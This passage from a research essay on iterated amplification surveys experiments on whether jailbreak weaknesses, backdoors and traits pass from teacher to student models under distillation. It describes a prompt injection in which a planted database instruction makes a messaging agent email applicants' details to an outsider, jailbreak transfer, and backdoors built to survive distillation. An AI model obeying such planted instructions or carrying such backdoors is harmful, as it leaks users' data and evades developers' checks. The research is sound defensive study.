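An amplified overseer consists of many agents asking each other questions, and a safeguard that works for one agent may not work for the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each separately protected by CaMeL. One searched a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

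The database agent and the coordinator both treated the planted text as untrusted and followed their programs. The coordinator then included its summary in a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator's requests as trusted instructions, so its planning model read the attacker's text and wrote a program that sent one message to Julie and another to the outsider. The researchers argue that, under fairly mild assumptions, any group of such agents has this flaw if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

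Their solution splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and untrusted data, which that model cannot see. Meta-execution uses labels for a similar purpose. In a test with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without protection, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and 0.0 percent with the new method. The demonstration shows that separate protection is weaker than the 0.2 percent suggests, because an attacker who knows where agents hand over data can get past it. The new method also made the agents less useful, though the strongest models lost little.

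### What distillation could undo

Almost none of these researchers went on to distil the amplified system, so their results concern s but not what happens to the next model. Nobody knows whether the gains compound over further rounds, but OpenAI's experiment would be simple to extend to test this. Developers could train o1-preview at its lowest thinking level to give the answers it gives at its highest, and then try the same prompts again. If the distilled model resisted them as well as the original had at its highest level, they could let it think for longer and see whether attacks became twice as hard once more.

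CaMeL's protection comes from the software around the models, so distillation could easily undo it. If developers trained M₁ to read a bid and reproduce the system's final decision in one step, M₁ would see the contractor's hidden instructions, and no separate program would limit what it did next. They could instead keep the software and distil only the models inside it, but the quarantined model would still read the bids and could still learn to misprice them.

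M₁ might learn a panel's errors more readily than any single judge's. Voting usually removes mistakes that only one or two judges make, so these rarely reach the training data, but it always keeps mistakes that most judges share, so M₁ could learn them. Evidence on this is mostly missing. Go programs are the main exception, because their training already includes distillation.

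## Experiments on whether distillation copies weaknesses

Researchers could measure whether weaknesses survive distillation by collecting attacks that work on one model (the teacher), training another model (the student) to imitate it, and trying the same attacks on the student. The share of the teacher's weaknesses that appear in the student is t. Some of the attacks would have worked on the student anyway, so researchers also need to try them on the student before distillation, or on a similar student that learned from a different teacher.

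In iterated amplification, the teacher would be the planner working with her copies of M₀. Researchers have mostly used a single network as the teacher instead, and trained the student to imitate its answers. Their results are therefore mainly evidence about imitation, and provide little evidence about a student that learns from the overseer's grades.

### Attacks that nobody planted

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to help with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied when a jailbreak for one model also works on another. They applied 33 jailbreaking techniques to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts. Twenty openly available models, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters, each answered every prompt ten times. GPT-4o-mini then scored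 each answer from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full help with the request.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary prompts. A language model internally represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest lists in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of these pairings found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. The more similar two large models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. All highly similar pairs of models shared jailbreaks, as did some dissimilar pairs.

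To find out whether copying causes this, they distilled three teachers into students from other model families. Qwen-2.5 7B (7 billion parameters) learned from Llama-3.1 8B, Llama-3.2 3B from Qwen-2.5 7B, and Qwen-2.5 14B from Gemma-2 27B. Each student learned to reproduce its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful one. The models still grew more alike, and similarity between the Gemma teacher and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked well on the student also became more likely to work on the teacher. This happened in all three pairs, regardless of how strong a jailbreak had to be to count, and also with new attacks the researchers developed against the distilled students.

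Angell et al. describe the student as inheriting the teacher's vulnerabilities, but they measured transfer from student to teacher. That measurement is useful to an attacker who wants to practise on a copy before attacking the original, but it doesn't show how many of the teacher's weaknesses the student inherited. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on the student before distillation, and 40 of them also work on the teacher. After distillation, half of the jailbreaks that work on the student also work on the teacher. The student may have picked up 20 more of the teacher's weaknesses, so that 60 out of 120 jailbreaks now work on both. Or it may have inherited nothing and only lost 20 weaknesses that the teacher never had, leaving 40 out of 80.

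The researchers tried the same 10,329 prompts on teachers and students, so they could probably calculate the rate in the other direction without new experiments. They would still need a control student trained on harmless answers from an unrelated model. They compared each student only with itself before distillation, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that particular teacher.

They also found that distilling one Llama model into a smaller one had almost no effect on similarity, likely because models in the same family are already similar. Successive generations in iterated amplification would usually come from the same family too, so M₁ could share many of M₀'s weaknesses before being trained on any of M₀'s answers.

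The revised version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) adds that jailbreaks that ask a model to play a character work on other models far more often than those that hide a request in a cipher. This fits the earlier argument that a weakness for flattery should survive copying more often than an isolated quirk like the autumn timetable.

Attacks that change a model's internal numbers seem to transfer less well than attacks that change its input text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on internal numbers broke the language models they targeted but failed on others, because two networks can give the same answers while representing the inputs differently. This does little to reassure the planner, since a contractor can only change the text of his bid. And if M₁ starts from M₀'s weights, the two may represent bids in much the same way,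 so even attacks on internal numbers could transfer.

Chance affects all such comparisons, as it did OpenAI's test with human attackers. Angell and his co-authors collected ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five, those answers included both a score of 0 and a score of 1. A single failed attack on the student is therefore weak evidence that distillation removed a weakness.

### Mistakes on ordinary inputs

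It is easier to study whether a student copies its teacher's ordinary mistakes, because researchers don't have to find attacks first. For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 networks on images, sound and text. In most experiments, the student had the same design and starting weights as its teacher. It learned from a mixture of the correct answers and the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible answer.

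Two networks trained on the same data will make some of the same mistakes without copying each other. To allow for this, the researchers trained a control network from the same starting weights, using only the correct answers and presenting the data in a different order. A second control used a fake teacher that gave every answer the same probability.

In one experiment, the teachers classified small photographs with about 64 percent accuracy. A student that relied mostly on its teacher disagreed with it on 13.6 percent of the test photographs, compared with 19.6 percent for the control trained on correct answers. Most of the extra agreement was on the teacher's mistakes. When the teacher was wrong, the student was about 12 percentage points more likely than the controls to give the same wrong answer. The increase in agreement was far smaller when the teacher was right.

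This means that the teacher's distinctive contribution consisted largely of its errors. It doesn't mean that students find mistakes easier to learn than correct answers, because the controls already agreed with the teacher on most of the photographs it got right, which left less room for improvement. In some experiments, larger students copied errors more disproportionately than smaller ones, which fits Christiano's expectation that a more competent imitator copies weaknesses more completely.

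Students copied much less from teachers that had learned their training answers almost perfectly. Such a teacher's predictions add little to the correct answers the student already has. In the planner's case, there are no correct answers to mix in, so M₁ would depend entirely on what the overseer said.

Developers also can't use a student's performance to judge how much it copied from its teacher. With the photographs, the student with the fake teacher reached 65.7 percent accuracy at its best setting, compared with 64.4 percent for the best student with a real teacher. Mixing uninformative answers with the correct ones apparently discouraged overconfidence, which helped more than the real teacher's knowledge did.

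Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested whether a student would copy one particular fault. They altered a small language model so that it wrote "tha" for "the", and its students learned the error. This shows that copying can be quite specific, but the students had constant practice because "the" is so common. They would get very little practice with the autumn timetable.

An older experiment helps explain how the patterns a network has learned show up in its answers. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) briefly trained a network to recognise ten kinds of object in photographs, then had it label all 50,000 of its training images. He discarded the images it labelled correctly and trained a new network on the other 18,768, keeping their wrong labels. The new network still recognised 49.7 percent of the test images, compared with 10 percent for guessing. In another test,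 he used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an 8. A new network trained on these labelled pictures read 91 percent of real digits correctly.

Wallace explained this as a form of distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them. The researchers he was responding to agreed and gave an example. A network may have learned that a green background suggests a frog, so it labels a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which often helps it recognise real frogs. They pointed out that such labels don't always recover the original network's behaviour, and cited Nakkiran's adversarial examples as a case where they don't.

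Wallace measured ordinary accuracy and did not test whether attacks carry over. In the reverse of the frog example, correctly labeled photographs of real frogs on grass teach a student to rely on green, and an attacker could then fool it with a green background. So the planner could check all of the overseer's answers, keep only the correct ones, and still pass on a flawed way of reaching them.

### Backdoors

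A backdoor is a weakness planted in a model, which behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Researchers who plant one in the teacher know exactly what to test for in the student. But a backdoor may be unlike a natural weakness. Whoever plants it usually tries to keep it from affecting ordinary answers, so those answers may contain little of it for a student to copy.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, started with six Llama 2 models containing existing types of backdoor. With the trigger present, these teachers answered between 10 and 93 percent of 300 harmful requests. The researchers distilled each teacher into a clean Llama 2 model, using ordinary instructions and the teacher's output probabilities. With the trigger present, the students answered fewer than 6 percent of the harmful requests. In half the cases, the trigger made them no more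 likely to answer.

The strongest result for a student was 5.7 percent with the trigger and 3.7 percent without it, a difference of about six requests out of 300. These backdoors therefore disappeared almost completely, mainly because their triggers hardly ever occur in ordinary instructions, so the students had almost no chance to learn what the triggers do.

De Muri and colleagues then built backdoors designed to survive distillation. One kind made the teacher answer harmful requests, and another made it reply in French. They tested both on three pairs of models:

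| Teacher and student | Behaviour | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 98.4% | 63.3% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 96.3% | 25.3% | 5.1% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 98.1% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Replies in French | 82.9% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
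| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Replies in French | 89.8% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Replies in French | 89.8% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The switch to French survived well in every pair, including the one that crossed between two companies' models. The results for harmful answers were less consistent. The Mistral student answered about a fifth of the harmful requests with or without the trigger, so the backdoor didn't survive. The Qwen student answered 45 percent without the trigger, compared with only 4 percent for its teacher, so an attacker could exploit it without knowing the trigger. A researcher who counted only the weaknesses that survived in their original form could easily miss this damage.

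In further tests, backdoors often survived even when the student learned from different instructions than the backdoors' designers had expected. The early failures are therefore better evidence about those particular backdoors than about distillation in general. The comparison suggests that an accidental weakness with a rare trigger will often disappear during distillation, but that a determined attacker who can tamper with M₀ might create one that lasts.

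### Text and output probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one. Developers can train a student model on the teacher's finished text, which contains only the chosen tokens, or on the teacher's probabilities, which also show how likely the alternatives were.

Suppose M₀ is given a bid that mentions a winter timetable. The phrase nearly triggers its fault, and M₀ gives a 2 percent probability to an absurdly low cost. Its written answer will almost always be the sensible figure. A student trained on the written answers will probably encounter nothing odd, but one trained on the probabilities gets the 2 percent every time. After many such bids, the second student could learn to connect timetables with low costs and react to "autumn timetable" without that phrase ever appearing in its training.

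Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared the two methods directly. They trained Qwen and Gemma teachers to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger appeared, then distilled them into models of the same size or smaller. One set of students learned the teacher's written answers to 3,000 everyday questions, and another learned its output probabilities on the same questions. With a trigger modelled on the backdoors that De Muri and colleagues had designed to survive, the students refused this often:

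| Student | Trained on text | Trained on output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The teachers refused at least 99 percent of the time when given this trigger. With three simpler triggers, students trained on output probabilities for the same questions refused between 6.5 and 46 percent of the time. Across all the triggers and training data, students trained on text refused 1.72 percent of the time, slightly less than the 2.19 percent for models that had not been trained on the teacher's outputs. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that text did not carry the backdoor in their experiments. They ran most conditions only once, so the individual figures are less certain than the overall gap.

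Simple triggers partly survived here, but De Muri and colleagues found that existing triggers disappeared even when students learned from probabilities. The difference may come from the behaviours the triggers produce. A safety-trained model can already refuse requests, so a weak signal from the teacher may be enough to make it do so, while making it answer harmful requests requires overcoming its training.

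Mansurov and colleagues nearly missed the effect because they first searched the students' answers for the one fixed sentence they had trained the teachers to refuse with. They never found it, even in the student that refused 85.5 percent of the time, because the students worded their refusals differently. They then had a language model judge whether each answer was a refusal, and people agreed with its judgments on 98 percent of a sample of 50. A search for exact copies of a teacher's bad behaviour can therefore make t look like zero when it isn't.

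Text did pass on the effects of other training. The researchers trained some teachers on questions from a difficult science test. Students that learned from these teachers' everyday answers raised their average score on the test from 26.3 to 31.1 percent, and they gained as much when they learned from probabilities. Lists of numbers written by the teachers also raised the scores a little. One of the students didn't improve when it learned from the everyday answers of a teacher that had not studied the test. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that studying for a test slightly changes a teacher's answers to many questions, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger appears.

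A bias should behave more like the test knowledge than like the backdoor. If M₀ always slightly favours one contractor, every comparison it writes will contain some evidence of this. De Muri and colleagues cite *Cascading Adversarial Bias* (Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) as showing that students pick up subtle biases through either kind of training. They note that the training answers in such cases already contain the bias, so a developer might detect it. A developer could miss a backdoor even after reading every answer.

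#### How much text would be needed

The protection that text offers depends on how much of it there is. Suppose that at some step the teacher gives each token w the probability p(w), and the student gives it q(w). Training on text lowers −log q(w) for the token the teacher chose. Training on probabilities lowers the gap between the two sets of probabilities, usually measured as

D(p, q) = Σ p(w) · log(p(w)/q(w))

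where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to p, then the average value of −log q(w) is

Σ p(w) · (−log q(w)) = D(p, q) + H(p)

where H(p) depends only on the teacher. Training can't change H(p), so on average both methods push the student in the same direction. They differ in how much text it takes to reveal an unlikely choice. If the teacher has a 0.1 percent chance of refusing each of 3,000 questions, about three of its written answers will be refusals, and the student may treat them as noise. The probabilities contain the 0.1 percent in all 3,000 cases.

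With enough samples, then, a student could learn from text what it would learn from the teacher's probabilities, so a result from 3,000 answers may not hold for 3 billion. This doesn't apply if the teacher always writes its most likely token, because the text then doesn't show which other tokens were almost as likely. More samples also won't help a student learn about a trigger if none of the questions make the teacher even slightly more likely to produce the bad behaviour.

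M₁ can copy only the planner's written answers, because she has no output probabilities. If a model took her place, as Hubinger suggests it sometimes could, the developers could train M₁ on that model's probabilities. M₁ would then learn more from each question, but it would also be easier for M₁ to copy M₀'s hidden weaknesses.

### When the trigger is in the training data

A contractor who wants to exploit the autumn timetable will mention it in his bids, and some of those bids may end up in the training questions. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation. They planted a backdoor in Qwen, Llama and Gemma teachers that made them refuse requests containing a rare string of letters. They then distilled each teacher into a smaller student using 3,000 prompts, 5 percent of which contained the string.

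They were interested in whether the student learned the same trigger or something vaguer, such as refusing whenever it sees strange letters. They therefore tested each model with the real trigger and six other strings of the same length, and calculated

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the other strings

A score of 1 means that only the real trigger works, and 0 means that any string works equally well or that none does. They also trained students without a teacher. These saw the same prompts, but with human-written answers to the ordinary ones and the fixed refusal after each prompt containing the trigger. The averages over three runs were:

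| Family and position of the string | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, at the end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random position | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the string was always at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. When its position varied, they depended much more on the teacher, and the Qwen students failed to learn the trigger either way.

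Models with the same score can behave quite differently. The Qwen teacher with the string at the end scored almost 0 because it also refused 99 percent of prompts with other strings. Its student refused 95 percent of prompts with the real trigger and 44 percent of those with other strings, so its weakness was narrower than its teacher's. The Gemma student with varied positions had a broader weakness than its teacher. It refused 79 percent of prompts with the real trigger and 26 percent of those with other strings, compared with 14 percent of the latter for its teacher.

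The string's position also affected whether the students refused. Gemma teachers trained with the string at the end of a request still refused most requests when the researchers moved it to the middle. Their students refused 85 to 88 percent of requests with the string at the end, but only 10 to 14 percent of those with it in the middle. Testing only the middle would have led the researchers to think the backdoor was nearly gone. The students had learned to refuse mainly when the string was where it had appeared in their own training prompts, so they copied only part of the teacher's behavior.

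Sumit and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent inheritance isn't inheritance, because students can learn the weakness from the poisoned examples alone. This is true in a narrow sense, but in the planner's case the bad examples would exist only because M₀ had misled her, so the weakness would still have passed from M₀ to M₁ and would count towards t. The experiments are more useful for showing how a weakness passes. When the string came at the end, the visible bad answers were nearly enough by themselves to produce the weakness in the Llama and Gemma models, so removing those answers from the training data should help. When the training prompts contained no triggers, selectivity stayed within 0.004 of zero for every family.

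The Qwen results show that apparently harmless answers can also affect how well a student learns the weakness. With the string at the end, students without a teacher refused about 10 percent of requests containing the trigger, while students trained on the teacher's text, but not its probabilities, refused 62 percent. Both groups had seen the same refusals, so the difference must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. The researchers suspect that a small Qwen model finds another Qwen model's writing easier to imitate than a person's, leaving more capacity for the few strange examples. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities as well as its text refused 95 percent of the requests.

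This also explains why the backdoor passed through text here but not in the experiments by Mansurov and colleagues. Their students' training data never included a teacher's response to the complete trigger, while the data here included 150 such responses. Whether the planner's records pass a weakness to M₁ may therefore depend more on how many successful attacks they contain than on whether M₁ learns from text.

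### Distilled models in use

Companies already release distilled models. Mansurov and colleagues note that DeepSeek used reasoning written by its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models, and that the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 used distillation to improve their smaller models. If a jailbreak works on both a student and its teacher, the student may have inherited the weakness, or it may have lost its own safety training or never had any.

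A student distilled only on solutions to maths problems is not trained to refuse dangerous requests, and the distillation may weaken any ability to refuse that it already had. De Muri and colleagues saw this happen with teachers that contained no backdoor. Their safety-trained Llama students answered roughly 10 percent of harmful requests after distillation on most kinds of ordinary data, and about 20 percent after distillation on maths. Angell and colleagues expected the same problem, so they mixed 5,120 of the student's own refusals into its training data.

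Copying a teacher's refusals doesn't always make a student safer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, trained three open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini to try to protect them against jailbreaks in languages other than English, but the training made them less safe. Evidently, a student can train on many examples of refusals without learning when to refuse.

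To separate these causes, developers could train two copies of the same student on answers to the same questions, using a different teacher for each copy. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on the first teacher and none of them work on the second. Of these 100, 30 work on the student before distillation, 70 work on the copy trained by the first teacher, and 55 work on the copy trained by the second. If the 30 are all among the 55, and the 55 are all among the 70, then the student had 30 of the weaknesses from the start, lost its protection against another 25 through the extra training, and acquired only 15 from the first teacher.

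An attacker can use all 70, whatever their origin, and all 70 would still be present when the student helped train its successor. But the right repair depends on the origin. Better safety training for the student might fix the 25 that came from lost protection. It might also suppress the 15 that came from the teacher, but those could return whenever the developers distilled from the same teacher again.

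## Experiments over many generations of distillation

A single round of distillation can't show what happens after ten. A weakness that partly survives one round might fade away in later rounds or persist at a lower level. Researchers have recently followed behaviours through longer chains of models, using distillation alone. They mostly studied traits (general tendencies, such as a fondness for owls) rather than weaknesses. Traits are easy to count, and they can pass between models through data that seem unrelated to them.

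### Learning a preference from numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a second copy of the same model on the rest. The copy came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them. This effect, which they called subliminal learning, also occurred when the training data was computer code or written-out reasoning, but mostly did not occur when the two models came from different base models.

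Part of the explanation is mathematical. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and training moves the teacher's weights by a small amount δ. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into the resulting change in answers to some set of questions. The teacher's answers then differ from the student's by Jδ. If training measures this gap by its square, one small step towards closing it moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

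δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the questions are about. A student with different starting weights would have a different J, and the argument would fail.

This guarantee covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) examines a whole training run, using small networks that read handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three more with no meaning. The researchers trained the student only to match its teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing. On 78 percent of training steps, the direction that improved the match also pointed slightly towards better digit reading. When the researchers removed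 the part of each step that pointed towards better digit reading, accuracy fell to 10 percent, though the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

The teacher also has to stay near the starting point it shares with the student. In a similar experiment, Chauhan and Shah (2026, *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*) trained a teacher in larger steps, which moved its weights further from that point. The teacher still read 95 percent of digits correctly, but its student did no better than chance. M₁ is therefore more likely to pick up M₀'s traits in this way if both began as the same base model and M₀ hasn't moved far from it.

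### The dispute over adapters

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect in language models to a single direction in a model's activations, the values it computes while processing text. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that learns to write the same numbers acquires a similar shift, which affects its answers about animals. When the researchers cancelled the shift in the teacher, its number lists almost stopped passing on the trait. Other base models represent animals differently, so the same lists don't teach them to like owls.

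Blank and colleagues saw traits pass this way only when they trained students with adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small, trainable correction. The adapter's rank limits how complex the correction can be. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the whole effect is a by-product of training with adapters, of which LoRA is the usual kind. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for owls) and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

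The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using the Qwen model's default prompt. At its best rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers under that prompt and 13 percent under an empty one, compared with 9 percent for the original model.

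Blank and colleagues found that the shift in activations still passed to students when all their weights were trained, though more weakly and less consistently than with an adapter. This is relevant to iterated amplification because a developer might well train all of M₁'s weights, so an effect that needs an adapter may not matter much. The digit-reading networks also had no adapters. Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results through OpenAI's training service, which doesn't disclose its method.

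### Ten generations of owls

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), a survey of what goes wrong when models learn from model-written data, suggested testing whether such traits survive several distillations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (September 2026), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues reported a test over ten distillations.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 90 examples in which every answer mentioned owls. This teacher then wrote 30,000 continuations of number lists, and a filter kept only those made up of digits and punctuation. The researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on them, had that copy write the next set, and continued to generation ten. They built three such chains from separately trained teachers, and only the teachers were trained on text about owls.

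They asked each model 20 new questions about choosing an animal, collected three answers to each, and counted the answers that mentioned an owl. The original Qwen never mentioned one in 300 answers. They also measured how far each model's activations had shifted from Qwen's in the direction the teachers had moved. For each chain, they took this direction from the other two chains' teachers, so that a model's score didn't depend on its own teacher's peculiarities.

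| Measure, averaged over the three chains | Teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention an owl | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% |
| The same, if every step lost as much as the first | 100% | 55.6% | 0.3% |
| Answers that mention an owl, with an empty system prompt | 80% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Shift in activations (late layer), relative to the teacher | 100% | about 75% | 57.5% |

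If each step had kept 55.6 percent of the previous rate, owls would have appeared in about 0.3 percent of the tenth generation's answers. The actual rate was about 75 times higher. A developer who measured one round and assumed the same proportional loss in every later round would have badly underestimated how long the trait lasts.

However, the first step isn't quite comparable with the others. The teacher learned from text about owls, while every later model learned from numbers, so much of the initial drop may come from that change. Among the models trained on numbers, each kept about 86 percent of its predecessor's rate up to generation five and about 93 percent after that. If the later models had also kept 86 percent, the rate at generation ten would have been 14 percent instead of 21. That gap is too small to establish that the decay is slowing, because each rate comes from only 60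 answers per chain. Vo and colleagues can't tell whether the preference will disappear or level off.

The amount of data also affected whether the trait passed on. Eight teachers, trained identically except for their random seeds, all mentioned owls in every test answer. The share of their number lists that survived the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent, because some teachers kept writing about owls instead of numbers. The teacher with the lowest share left only 444 usable lists, and its student showed no clear preference. When the researchers cut another teacher's data to the same size, its students' owl rate fell from 37 to 4 percent on an older set of questions. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three main teachers because most of their lists survived, so the decay rates come from chains in which transfer was likely to work.

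### A trait that tests can miss

When the researchers emptied the system prompt, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls. The teachers still mentioned them in 80 percent of answers, so the questions could elicit the preference. The students' activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction on every question, by about 30 percent as much as under the usual prompt.

A shift in that direction doesn't prove a hidden preference for owls, because the chain that began with only 444 lists also showed some shift under the usual prompt, although it never clearly acquired the preference. Vo and colleagues therefore measured how the activations of each tenth-generation model differed from the original Qwen's under the usual prompt, then added this difference to Qwen's activations while it generated text. Even with an empty system prompt, Qwen mentioned owls in 19 percent of its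 answers. The same procedure with models from two non-transmitting chains produced no mentions of owls.

So the training had left something in the students that could produce the behaviour, but the researchers had to add it at a strength close to that of the activations. The test doesn't show that the students were close to mentioning owls under an empty prompt.

If the city's developers train M₁ with a standard set of instructions and test it without them, they might find nothing wrong, then bring the fault back by restoring the instructions when they put M₁ to use. Testing M₁ with the instructions people will use takes little extra work and avoids this mistake. It doesn't cover every text that might revive a hidden behaviour, and a contractor can try many.

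Developers who want to find an unknown weakness by looking at activations have a harder task than Vo and colleagues, who knew they were looking for owls and had the teachers to compare with. Developers could still compare M₁ with its base model and amplify the difference, as in the last test, but they would have to recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

Nobody has checked whether a model that shows no preference can pass one on. If it can, finding no preference in one generation would be weak evidence that the next has none.

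### Seven traits, and when they grow

The preference for owls only faded. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any of seven traits would grow stronger instead, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism, contempt for humanity and a tendency to give harmful advice. The models wrote ordinary text in which the trait was visible, so this wasn't subliminal learning. Another language model scored each trait from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted a trait as growing if its score had risen at least 15 points by the fourth round or later.

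In one set of experiments, each new model started from the same initial model and imitated its predecessor's answers to requests for advice. The traits usually held steady or decayed. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds. Growth was rare and fragile. Superstitious optimism grew in a chain that began with 24 examples, but adding two more examples made it fade almost to nothing. When the researchers repeated the 24-example chain ten times with different random seeds, the trait never grew. In related experiments with free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

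Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make it more likely to write the preferred one. The preferred answers were prepared examples of the trait in the first round and came from the latest model after that. In the main version of the experiment, the rejected answers came from the initial model, as if users liked each update better than the original. When each round continued from the previous model's weights, traits often grew until they reached an extreme. When each round restarted from the initial weights, growth mostly vanished. In the one exception, it stopped after the second round.

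This growth usually made the writing worse too. The most superstitious model eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, a change any planner would notice. The damage was milder under continual preference training, where sentences became very short but mostly still made sense.

These results support the earlier concern about continuing from old weights, especially if the overseer's approval is biased in the same direction every round. A planner who always rates flattering drafts a little too highly could make M₁, M₂ and M₃ steadily more flattering. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many rounds of preference training build on one another. But they used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, and their preference training involved no judge who could change her mind.

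### A theory of repeated distillation

In October 2026, Yi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Reliability-Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation*, worked out when a behaviour should decay, hold steady or grow. Their imaginary model either answers or refuses each question, and every question is either harmless or hazardous. If a teacher answers a share p of the hazardous questions, its student answers

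p′ = p·u + (1 − p)·v

where

u = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h + γ))) and v = 1/(1 + e^(−2(h − γ)))

Here h is the student's inclination to answer before distillation, and γ is how strongly distillation pulls the student towards the teacher's response. So u is the chance that the student answers where the teacher did, and v is the chance that it answers where the teacher refused.

If every student starts from the same base model, u and v stay fixed, and the formula works like the earlier count of weaknesses, with u − v in place of s·t and v in place of a. Suppose u is 60 percent and v is 1 percent. If the first teacher answers every hazardous question, the next three models answer 60, 36 and 22 percent of them. The rate eventually settles at about 2.4 percent, however many the first teacher answered.

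Yi and colleagues also consider students that begin with some of their teacher's inclinations. A student loses a fraction α of them before distillation, for instance because it is smaller. The outcome depends on whether α exceeds

α_c = tanh γ / (1 + tanh γ)

Since tanh γ is always below 1, this threshold is always below one half.

| How each student starts | What happens over many generations |
|---|---|
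| From the same base model | The behaviour settles at one level, whatever the first teacher did |
| With a loss above α_c | All inclinations decay, until the model answers half of all questions at random |
| With a smaller loss | The behaviour settles at a lasting level, and the first teacher determines its direction |
| With no loss | The inclination grows without limit in the direction it began |

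With no loss, if the first model answers 60 percent of hazardous questions, the rate among its descendants approaches 100 percent, but if it answers 40 percent, the rate approaches zero. The predicted growth roughly matches what Roe and colleagues saw when weights carried over, although they used preference training and the theory describes imitation.

Yi and colleagues compared their account of refusals with two published experiments but left their predictions about distillation for others to test. The owl chains offer a partial test, because every student started from the same base model. For a behaviour that the base model rarely shows, the formula gives a final level below the base model's rate, which for owls was under 1.3 percent. A steady loss of about 10 percent per generation would fit this prediction. If the preference levelled off near 20 percent, the theory would be wrong about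 owls.

### From a trait to a weakness

The owl results probably apply best to weaknesses that affect most of what a model writes, such as excessive trust in confident bidders. M₀'s reaction to the autumn timetable is more like the backdoors that failed to pass through ordinary text in the one-step experiments. Over ten generations, an isolated quirk like that should fade faster than the owl preference did, unless later models start from M₀'s weights or the training data keep including the phrase.

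But distillation made the owl preference more like a backdoor. The teachers had it with or without a system prompt, while their students showed it almost only under the prompt they had trained with. A similar change could make a weakness harder for developers to find without making it harmless.

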